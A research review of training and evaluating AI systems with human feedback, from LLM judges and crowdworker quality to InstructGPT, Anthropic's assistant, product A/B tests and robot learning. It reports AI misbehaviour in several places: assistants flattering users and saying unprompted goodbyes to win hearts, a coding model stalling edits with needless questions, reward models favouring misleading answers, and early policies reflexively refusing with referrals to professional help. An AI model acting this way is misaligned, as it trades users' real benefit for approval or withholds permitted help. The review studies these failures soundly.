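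Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone conceals errors. They told language models to answer in an authoritative style, a cautious style or their usual one. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked factual errors in the answers and were encouraged to check claims online. The three researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

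| Style | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers' count. Overall quality scores from a separate group of raters rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals to answer did.

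The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so their counts are an imperfect standard, and the two columns do not cover exactly the same answers. Still, the gap is wide enough to matter for any experiment that measures improvement by general preference. A separate fact-check by people with time and expertise would catch factual errors that a preference score misses. Another problem is that training a model on such preferences may teach it to persuade its raters.

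### Language models as judges

LLM judges make large samples affordable, and developers usually defend them by citing agreement with people. Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters the judges, because two raters who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Judges that agreed with human experts about 85% of the time had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

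A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet strongly favoured the answer in one position on the page. Qwen's bias amounted to choosing that position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Because the bias varies between judges, a team has to test the one it uses.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is especially a problem when the judge also supplied the AI labels used to train one arm, because it may favour that arm for matching its own preferences. But earlier work probably overstated the effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reasoned that a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, so they replaced that answer with another model's equally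 poor one. On one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. With this control, about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and for Gemma 2 9B the excess was 22.9 points.

Hiding authorship from a model judge can reduce its preference for its own outputs, but a judge unrelated to either arm is safer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each set. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised scores for sets marked as their own, whether or not the label was true. With ordinary text, blinding may not be enough. Feng and colleagues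 gave three chatbots the same blinded comparisons as their physicians, and GPT-5.5 still rated its own answers much more favourably than the physicians did. All three chatbots generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ordered the others differently.

The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications, so the correct intervals were two to three times as wide. Judging more outputs with the same model and prompt does not remove this uncertainty, but averaging over several judges and prompts helps. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are compared, applying a single correction to both would mislead if the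 judge is more accurate on one system's outputs than on the other's.

### Attentive raters, and human ones

Human ratings need checks too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of ambiguous uses of "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Discarding raters can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A team should therefore set its exclusion rules before seeing which system won.

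Some crowdworkers use chatbots to do their tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill it in.

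These figures are for written answers, so they apply directly to demonstrations, where a "human-written" training set may be partly machine-written. Raters who only click on the better of two summaries have less reason to use a chatbot, and the survey does not measure how often they do. If they did, a comparison between human and AI labels would partly be between AI and AI. The researchers' most common warning signs were a recognisable AI style and implausibly fast completion. Clicks don't reveal a writing style, so timing and attention checks matter more for preference labels.

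### Running the comparison

Blinding means that raters do not know which system produced which output. Feng and colleagues removed the vendors' names, displayed all answers in the same format and randomised which appeared first. They also separately analysed the responses of physicians who already had OpenEvidence accounts, since regular users might recognise its style. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and supplied most of the questions, so the result applies best to questions like those its users ask.

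Robot experiments need the same care, because the person resetting the objects can help a favoured policy without meaning to. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran all the policies in random order from one starting arrangement before moving to the next, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Mixing the policies this way also spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention evenly among them.

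Evaluation raters should also be different people from those who supplied the training labels. A reward model learns its labellers' quirks along with their good judgement. If the same 25 people then evaluate the policy, they will rate it higher for matching those quirks, and a clustered standard error will not reveal the problem. Kirk and colleagues asked their original raters to judge the trained models, which suited a study of personalisation but would overstate a gain for the general public.

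New raters still have to represent the people the system will serve. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Their combined scores were reliable, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, but the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. A summariser could therefore improve by one panel's standard and not by the other's.

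## Training on people's ratings of model outputs

Early experiments with ratings used simple game-playing agents. Ratings made these agents learn faster, but they could end up weaker than agents trained on the game's score.

### Training an agent with a button

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and presses one button for a good move and another for a bad one. The program learns to predict these presses, then makes the move it predicts the person will rate highest. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that the predicted approval can completely replace the game's own reward.

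Agents learn quickly with this method because people look ahead when they judge. A Tetris player can see immediately that a badly placed piece has left a hole, while the score may not reflect the damage until many moves later. Knox and Stone's TAMER agents played passably after a few games, when agents learning from the score were still clearing almost no lines. But after thousands of games, the best score-trained agents cleared far more lines than the TAMER agents ever did. The TAMER agents had learned what their trainers approved of, which only roughly matches what maximises the score.

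The obvious remedy is to use both human feedback and the score. One method trains a TAMER agent and a score-driven agent in parallel and takes a weighted average of their policies, though in 2019 the best way to combine the two was an open question. An agent can also surpass its trainer, since people can often recognise good play that they could not produce. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network to predict the feedback, an agent trained with fifteen minutes of button presses outscored its trainers at the Atari game Bowling.

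Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 showed that training on people's ratings could also improve summaries and chatbot answers. Their models were far weaker than today's, but their designs are unusually well documented.

### Summaries (2020)

Stiennon and colleagues mainly compared Reddit summarisers trained only by supervised fine-tuning with ones trained further on people's ratings. They measured how often labellers preferred each model's summaries to the Reddit users' own TL;DRs. A rating-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the TL;DRs 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A rating-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters beat them about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

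Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger rating-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% of its supervised counterpart's and 23% of the TL;DRs. The biggest improvement was in coverage of the posts' important points.

The team took unusual care over the labels. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour and gave them feedback on their choices. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

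The experiment also compared the reward model with ROUGE, an automatic measure. The team drew many summaries of each post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score from either ROUGE or the reward model. As they drew more summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models, but only about 50% of pairs written by a rating-trained model, which is no better than chance. Ratings therefore worked better than the standard automatic measure of the time. The experiment did not test AI labels, which later researchers tried on the same task.

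To test transfer, the team gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise:

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| The same, plus ratings of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised training on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
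| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on ratings of Reddit summaries closed about 85% of the gap between the model with supervised training on Reddit and the one with supervised training on news. The result is less impressive because copying an article's first three sentences beat every model in the table. The researchers checked the labellers' reasoning and mostly agreed with it. Many of the highlights, which served as reference summaries, assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and some contained facts that were not in the article.

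The experiment lacks an important comparison with models trained on summaries written by the same labellers in the same number of hours. This would have been a fair test, but the team judged it too expensive. Collecting the ratings took thousands of labeller hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The supervised models learned only from summaries that Reddit users had written. The experiment therefore supports adding ratings to ordinary found examples, but it doesn't show whether ratings work better than carefully written examples. The team tested the models only on summarising, so it would have missed any loss of other abilities.

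### InstructGPT (2022)

InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time: the original, the original with a prompt containing examples of good answers, a version with SFT on contractors' demonstrations, and that SFT version trained further on the contractors' ratings. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, so the reward model had far more than 33,000 comparisons to train on.

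Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points) and to a prompted version of GPT-3 in 71% (±4). They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

These figures combine the effects of demonstrations and ratings. The SFT model was trained on the demonstrations but not the ratings, so comparing InstructGPT with it isolates the effect of the ratings. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time (±2), a lead of about 176 Elo points. Its 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a lead of about 301. If Elo leads add up, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the demonstrations account for the other 125 points, equivalent to a 67% win rate over GPT-3, and the ratings account for nearly three-fifths of the total gain.

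That split is only approximate. The same arithmetic gives the prompt with examples about 146 points, more than it gives the demonstrations, yet labellers ranked the SFT model above the prompted one. The ratings stage also added new prompts and used much more computation, about 60 petaflop/s-days for the final model against 4.9 for the SFT model. No model was trained with the extra labelling time spent on more demonstrations instead. The 73.4% therefore measures the benefit of adding the whole ratings stage, which may be larger than the benefit of ratings over demonstrations for the same labelling time.

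Two further arms tested whether existing data would have worked instead. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public dataset collections, FLAN and T0. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts, and the T0 version won only 26.8%. The two collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

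The contractors who supplied the training data also did most of the judging, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their tastes. To check, the team hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose ratings they had been trained on. The gain does not depend heavily on the original contractors, though the second group came from the same hiring firms.

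InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it involved code. The evidence for this is a handful of examples that the researchers chose. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This difference again includes the effect of the demonstrations.

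But training on ratings lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced these losses with little effect on labellers' preferences. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other tests.

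### A helpful and harmless assistant (2022)

A month later, a team at Anthropic published a similar experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They started with a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to behave as though its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant. They did not train it on human-written demonstrations, so any later improvement came from the ratings and the reinforcement learning.

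Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data they asked for help and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the worse one. The comparisons came in three batches:

| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
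|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Rating-trained models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

The team selected crowdworkers for how well they wrote, without testing their judgement. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The team told the workers in their instructions that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with broken web links.

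Training on the ratings still produced clear gains. Crowdworkers preferred the rating-trained models to the starting model, and they preferred the final version's replies to professional writers' replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that the comparison with writers may not reflect performance on real tasks.

The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings conflicted. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful reply, and those trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful one. Some early policies told users to seek professional help whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to avoid harm, and the data contained few examples of a good way to handle a harmful request because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in red-teaming conversations.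 Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

On standard benchmarks, Bai and colleagues' models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, and scored about the same when it did. Their smaller models scored worse. InstructGPT's scores had fallen even at its largest size, but the two teams mostly used different tests. Of the tests on which InstructGPT had declined, Bai and colleagues report only HellaSwag. They also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, a format that favours large models.

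Some of the skill carried over to programming. The team took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them on the same conversational ratings, which involved almost no code. The larger models then solved more programming problems, but adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

### Feedback from people using a product

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers to their own. A company with enough users can run an A/B test, assigning them at random to different versions of a system. This rules out the possibility that one version looks better only because it attracted more satisfied people. However, companies tend to record what users click, which may have little to do with whether they benefit.

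Three companies have published results of this kind, all from tests on their own products. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) covers companion chatbots at Chai Research. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's AI assistant on heart emojis. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a system that suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code on request.

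| Company-run test | Outcome | Change | What the outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai (Irvine and colleagues) | Users still active on day 30 | +30.3% | Engagement |
| Meta, low weight on hearts (Han and colleagues) | Heart reactions per message | +9.7% | Momentary approval |
| Meta, high weight on hearts | Heart reactions per message | +28% | Momentary approval |
| Cursor Tab (Jackson and colleagues), no randomisation described | Share of suggestions accepted | +28% | Immediate usefulness |
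| Cursor Composer (Cursor) | Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | Closest to benefit |

The company Chai used a small reward model to score four candidate replies from its chatbot and showed the user the highest-scoring one, without retraining the chatbot itself. The reward model had learned from whether users kept talking and whether they pressed a button to get a different reply. In the 30-day test, new users in the comparison group talked to the same chatbot without the reward model.

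The results depended on the training signal. Predicting whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. Predicting whether the user would ask for another reply made conversations 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two gave the 30.3% in the table, with a margin of 4.5 points. A developer who measured only conversation length would have chosen the signal that improved retention least. Neither outcome measures whether users were better off, since people can return every day to a companion chatbot that does them no good. Irvine and colleagues left several results in the paper as unfilled placeholders, so its smaller findings deserve less trust.

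**Meta.** Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in the weight given to hearts. The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to about 128.

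The smaller gain, 9.7%, is uncertain. Its published 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 19% and assumes that prompts are independent, even though Meta randomised users, not prompts. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of just 0.02 among each user's reactions would make the result statistically insignificant. The 28% increase would remain significant even if that correlation were much stronger.

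As hearts increased, the average score from the helpfulness reward model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 4% in the low-weight version and by 16% in the high-weight one. The tone became more cheerful, the models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. Users often give a heart to a warm goodbye, and the high-weight version sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Early hearts correlate with later use of the assistant, but this is a correlation among users and not an effect of training. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update later made it widely known that what users approve of can differ greatly from what benefits them.

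**Cursor.** For Tab, the training reward expresses a policy about when to interrupt. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

```
0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25
```

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they worked at the same pace. Having fewer useless interruptions is a real benefit, but the higher acceptance rate alone might have suggested that the model had become 28% more helpful. Jackson and colleagues compare the new model with the old one but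 do not describe a randomised test.

Acceptance is also easy to inflate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that focusing on it can favour many short, simple suggestions, and describes moving towards counting the accepted characters that remain in the code. The Composer test used a similar outcome. Besides the small rise in surviving edits, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its edits. At Chai, an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. According to daily.dev, Cursor found that its models could learn to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Avoiding risky edits this way would raise the share that survive without helping the programmer.

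### What determines the yield

Adding labels improves a reward model, but with steadily diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so eight times as many labels added about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points with no extra labels.

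Reward-model accuracy is a poor predictor of the final policy's quality, so Chai's measurement with live users is more informative. In that measurement, ten times as much data lengthened conversations by a further 11.4 percentage points relative to the baseline, or about 3.4 points per doubling. The trend continued up to 24 million examples. These labels cost almost nothing to collect. For a team paying people for every comparison, more data would stop being worth the money much sooner.

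**Labels on the current policy's outputs.** As a policy improves, old comparisons cover less of what it writes. Bai and colleagues tested whether newer data helps by training two policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only the first batch of comparisons, and the other used an even mixture of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

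Factors other than freshness may also have contributed. The later batches contained better replies, and the crowdworkers had probably improved with practice. The later comparisons were also harder, with the final reward model predicting 74% of choices correctly in the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. An experimental arm with equally good replies from an unrelated model would show whether it matters that the policy wrote them.

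Cursor's method needs fresh data because the formula that turns acceptances into an update assumes that the current model made the suggestions. After each update, data from the previous model no longer meets that assumption. Cursor therefore releases a new version of Tab, collects reactions and prepares the next update in a cycle of one and a half to two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect reactions at a pace few teams could match with paid raters.

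Random mistakes by raters do surprisingly little damage. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labellers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve, and including low-confidence labels worked better than discarding them. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to collect one label for each of three different pairs.

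Mistakes that raters share are more serious, because extra labels only reinforce them. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers were satisfied with summaries that the researchers considered poor, which is why Stiennon and colleagues put so much effort into training labellers and giving them feedback. The unchecked web links in Anthropic's data are another example. Anthropic's reward models also made a few confident errors on a separate test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. None of the three language-model experiments compared policies that differed only in the skill of the people who labelled the training data, so it is unknown how much that skill matters.

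## Training on demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrations can contain behaviour that a policy would almost never produce by chance, such as the exact movements that seat a memory card in its slot, so they give trial and error a useful starting point. Ratings can only reward behaviour that the policy has already produced. Demonstrations also record how people behave, which a task score leaves out. A robot that carries a table with someone needs to predict which way that person is likely to turn, and a count of tables delivered doesn't contain that information. Researchers have tested the value of a starting point mainly with games and robots, and the value of data on how people behave with a cooperative cooking game.

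### How small errors compound

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns, by supervised learning, to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage was behaviour cloning on text.

Long tasks expose its weakness. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and a task has 100 steps:

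```
chance of an error-free run = 0.99^100 = 0.37
```

A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 100 steps in five seconds. If its policy has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, nearly two in three of these runs will contain at least one mistake. Over 25 seconds, or 500 steps, the chance of a run without mistakes falls below 1%. To complete 90% of 100-step runs without a mistake, the policy would need an error rate of about one mistake per thousand steps.

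Expert demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so one mistake tends to lead to more. If a system has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, a 100-step run contains about 37 errors on average in the worst case, where every later step also goes wrong. It would average one error if mistakes didn't lead to more. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) calls this the DAgger problem, after the paper people usually cite when discussing it.

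The DAgger algorithm reduces the problem by having an expert label the situations the policy itself reaches. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a variant that suits robots, the expert watches and takes the controls when the robot does badly, and the policy learns to imitate the correction. Both methods need an expert to be available throughout training. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) that the policy can never learn to do better than the expert, because DAgger only imitates.

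### Faster learning in Atari games

Hester and colleagues combined demonstrations with the game's own score. In deep Q-learning, a network predicts the future score that each possible action will lead to, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Demonstrations are awkward training data for such a network because they show only what followed from the actions the player chose. For all the other actions, the network may predict absurdly high scores. The new method, DQfD, therefore adds a term to the training loss:

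```
loss = max over actions a of [ Q(a) + margin(a) ] - Q(demonstrated action)
```

Q(a) is the predicted future score for action a. The margin is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. If Q is 2.0 for the demonstrated action and 1.5 for another, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 - 2.0, or 0.3. Training widens the gap between the two values until it reaches 0.8. After this initial phase, the agent starts to play and learns from both its own games and the demonstrations.

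The experiment compared DQfD with a similar agent that learned from the score alone and with an agent that learned only by imitation, on 42 randomly chosen Atari games. Each agent's results were averaged over four training runs. One person had played each game 3 to 12 times, and the recordings contained between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game. That is about 6 to 84 minutes of play if each transition spans four frames at 60 frames a second.

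Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored the score-only agent in 41 of the 42 games. The score-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also had a higher mean score than imitation alone in 39 games. Imitation alone scored lower than the demonstrator in every game. DQfD beat the demonstrator's best attempt in 14 games.

How long the benefit lasted depended on the game. In Road Runner, where agents usually learn to exploit the scoring in a way people don't, DQfD's lead disappeared after 36 million steps. Pitfall has many penalties and very few rewards, and no earlier agent had earned a positive reward there. DQfD averaged 50.8 points. In a game like Pitfall, demonstrations can determine whether an agent learns at all, rather than just saving time as they do in a game like Road Runner.

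The score-only agent also lacked a regularisation term, which discourages overfitting, so the demonstrations were not the only difference between the two arms. Comparisons with earlier published agents are even less controlled, because those agents treated every reward as worth at most 1. In Private Eye, a reward of 25,000 therefore counted the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues compressed large rewards without capping them, which may explain part of their record score in that game. A more demanding comparison is with an automated method that encourages exploration by giving a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations. DQfD learned the better policy in four of the six sparse-reward games on which both methods ran, so part of the benefit of the demonstrations was available without a person.

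### Removing human games from AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which a player has about 10^26 possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions before winning or losing. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested what the human games contributed by taking them out and putting them back one use at a time:

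| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

For comparison, the game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418. Without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than that.

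The human games did surprisingly little for reinforcement learning when they were used only as a starting point. Reinforcement learning then improved the imitation policy by only 84 points, which corresponds to beating the original policy about 62% of the time. The penalty for straying from human play, which works like the KL penalty in RLHF, added 380 points. Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why the policy needs to stay close to human play. A policy that fights well with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. Trial and error therefore steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to fly them, and the penalty keeps it trying such strategies.

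Vinyals and colleagues ran this ablation in a simplified setting, with one map, one of the game's three races and a limit of 10 billion training steps. Human games were very valuable within that budget, but the result doesn't rule out that a program could learn StarCraft without them. In Go and chess, programs have surpassed human play by learning from exact wins and losses alone. The human games were also easy for DeepMind to obtain, because players had already recorded them for other reasons.

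In the full game, the imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players on the official matchmaking system. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final version ranked above 99.8%.

### Learning how people play

An agent that expects others to play perfectly does no worse when an opponent errs in a competitive game, but it can do worse when a partner errs in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. The agent plans for a reward of 3 in the competitive game and gets 7 because the person makes a poor choice, but in the cooperative game it plans for 8 and gets 1.

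They then tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They used behaviour cloning on half of these games to create a simulated human partner, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to score well alongside it. The agent thus learned its own best response to the behaviour in the demonstrations. Two comparison agents trained without human data, one with copies of itself (self-play) and the other with a population of similar agents.

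The agents were then tested with a separate simulated partner built from the second half of the recordings. Both rivals scored far lower with this partner than with agents of their own type, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model outscored both rivals in three layouts and roughly matched the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population), though smaller than in simulation.

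That significance is probably overstated. The test has 224 degrees of freedom for error with only 60 participants, so it seems to treat several games by the same person as independent results.

In one layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. People partly made up for this by learning the agents' habits, which the simulated partner could not do. This may be why the gap was smaller with real people.

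Carroll and colleagues also raised a rival explanation. The simulated human was more erratic than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to a wider range of situations, which means that any erratic partner might have helped. They thought this unlikely because the population-trained agent should also have been more robust and still did badly. But they did not test the explanation directly by training an agent with a partner that was equally erratic and unlike a person.

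Later work gives the rival explanation some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle many machine-generated ways of playing. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). But training with varied partners can still leave an agent unprepared for a particular person's preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which describes a kitchen that also has tomatoes, an agent trained with a varied pool of skilled partners added onions to the tomato soup a human partner was making, which spoiled it. All the partners in its pool had played for the highest score, so it had never encountered one who preferred tomatoes.

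A poor model of people can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that used the first simulated human to predict its partner's moves, but the program got stuck in loops when they paired it with the second.

### Correcting a robot while it practises

Trial and error costs more on a real robot than in a game, because the robot can break things and someone usually has to reset the scene. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects the robot during reinforcement learning. Training proceeds as follows:

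1. An operator steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes. From the camera images, a classifier learns to recognise success, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches, taking over with a handheld controller when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The algorithm updates the policy from equal shares of human data (demonstrations and corrections) and the robot's practice.

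Operators intervene often at first, and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections. If the operator often takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the algorithm overestimates how well the policy performs.

The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling an IKEA shelf and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. HIL-SERL trained for one to two and a half hours on most tasks and six hours on the timing belt, then succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

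On ten of the twelve tasks in that average, the imitation policy was trained using HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. On the other two, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, corrections were impractical and the imitation policy learned from demonstrations alone. Across the ten matched tasks, imitation succeeded 54% of the time.

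Both arms had human corrections, so this gap measures what reinforcement learning added to them. To find out what people added to reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues removed human input on three tasks:

| Training method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Imitation with corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% | not run |
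| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without demonstrations or corrections, reinforcement learning failed at every task, even though people had helped by providing the examples used to train its reward classifier. With 200 demonstrations, it mastered the flipping task but never completed the dashboard task. Corrections were decisive on the two assembly tasks, where the robot must keep adjusting as the parts touch.

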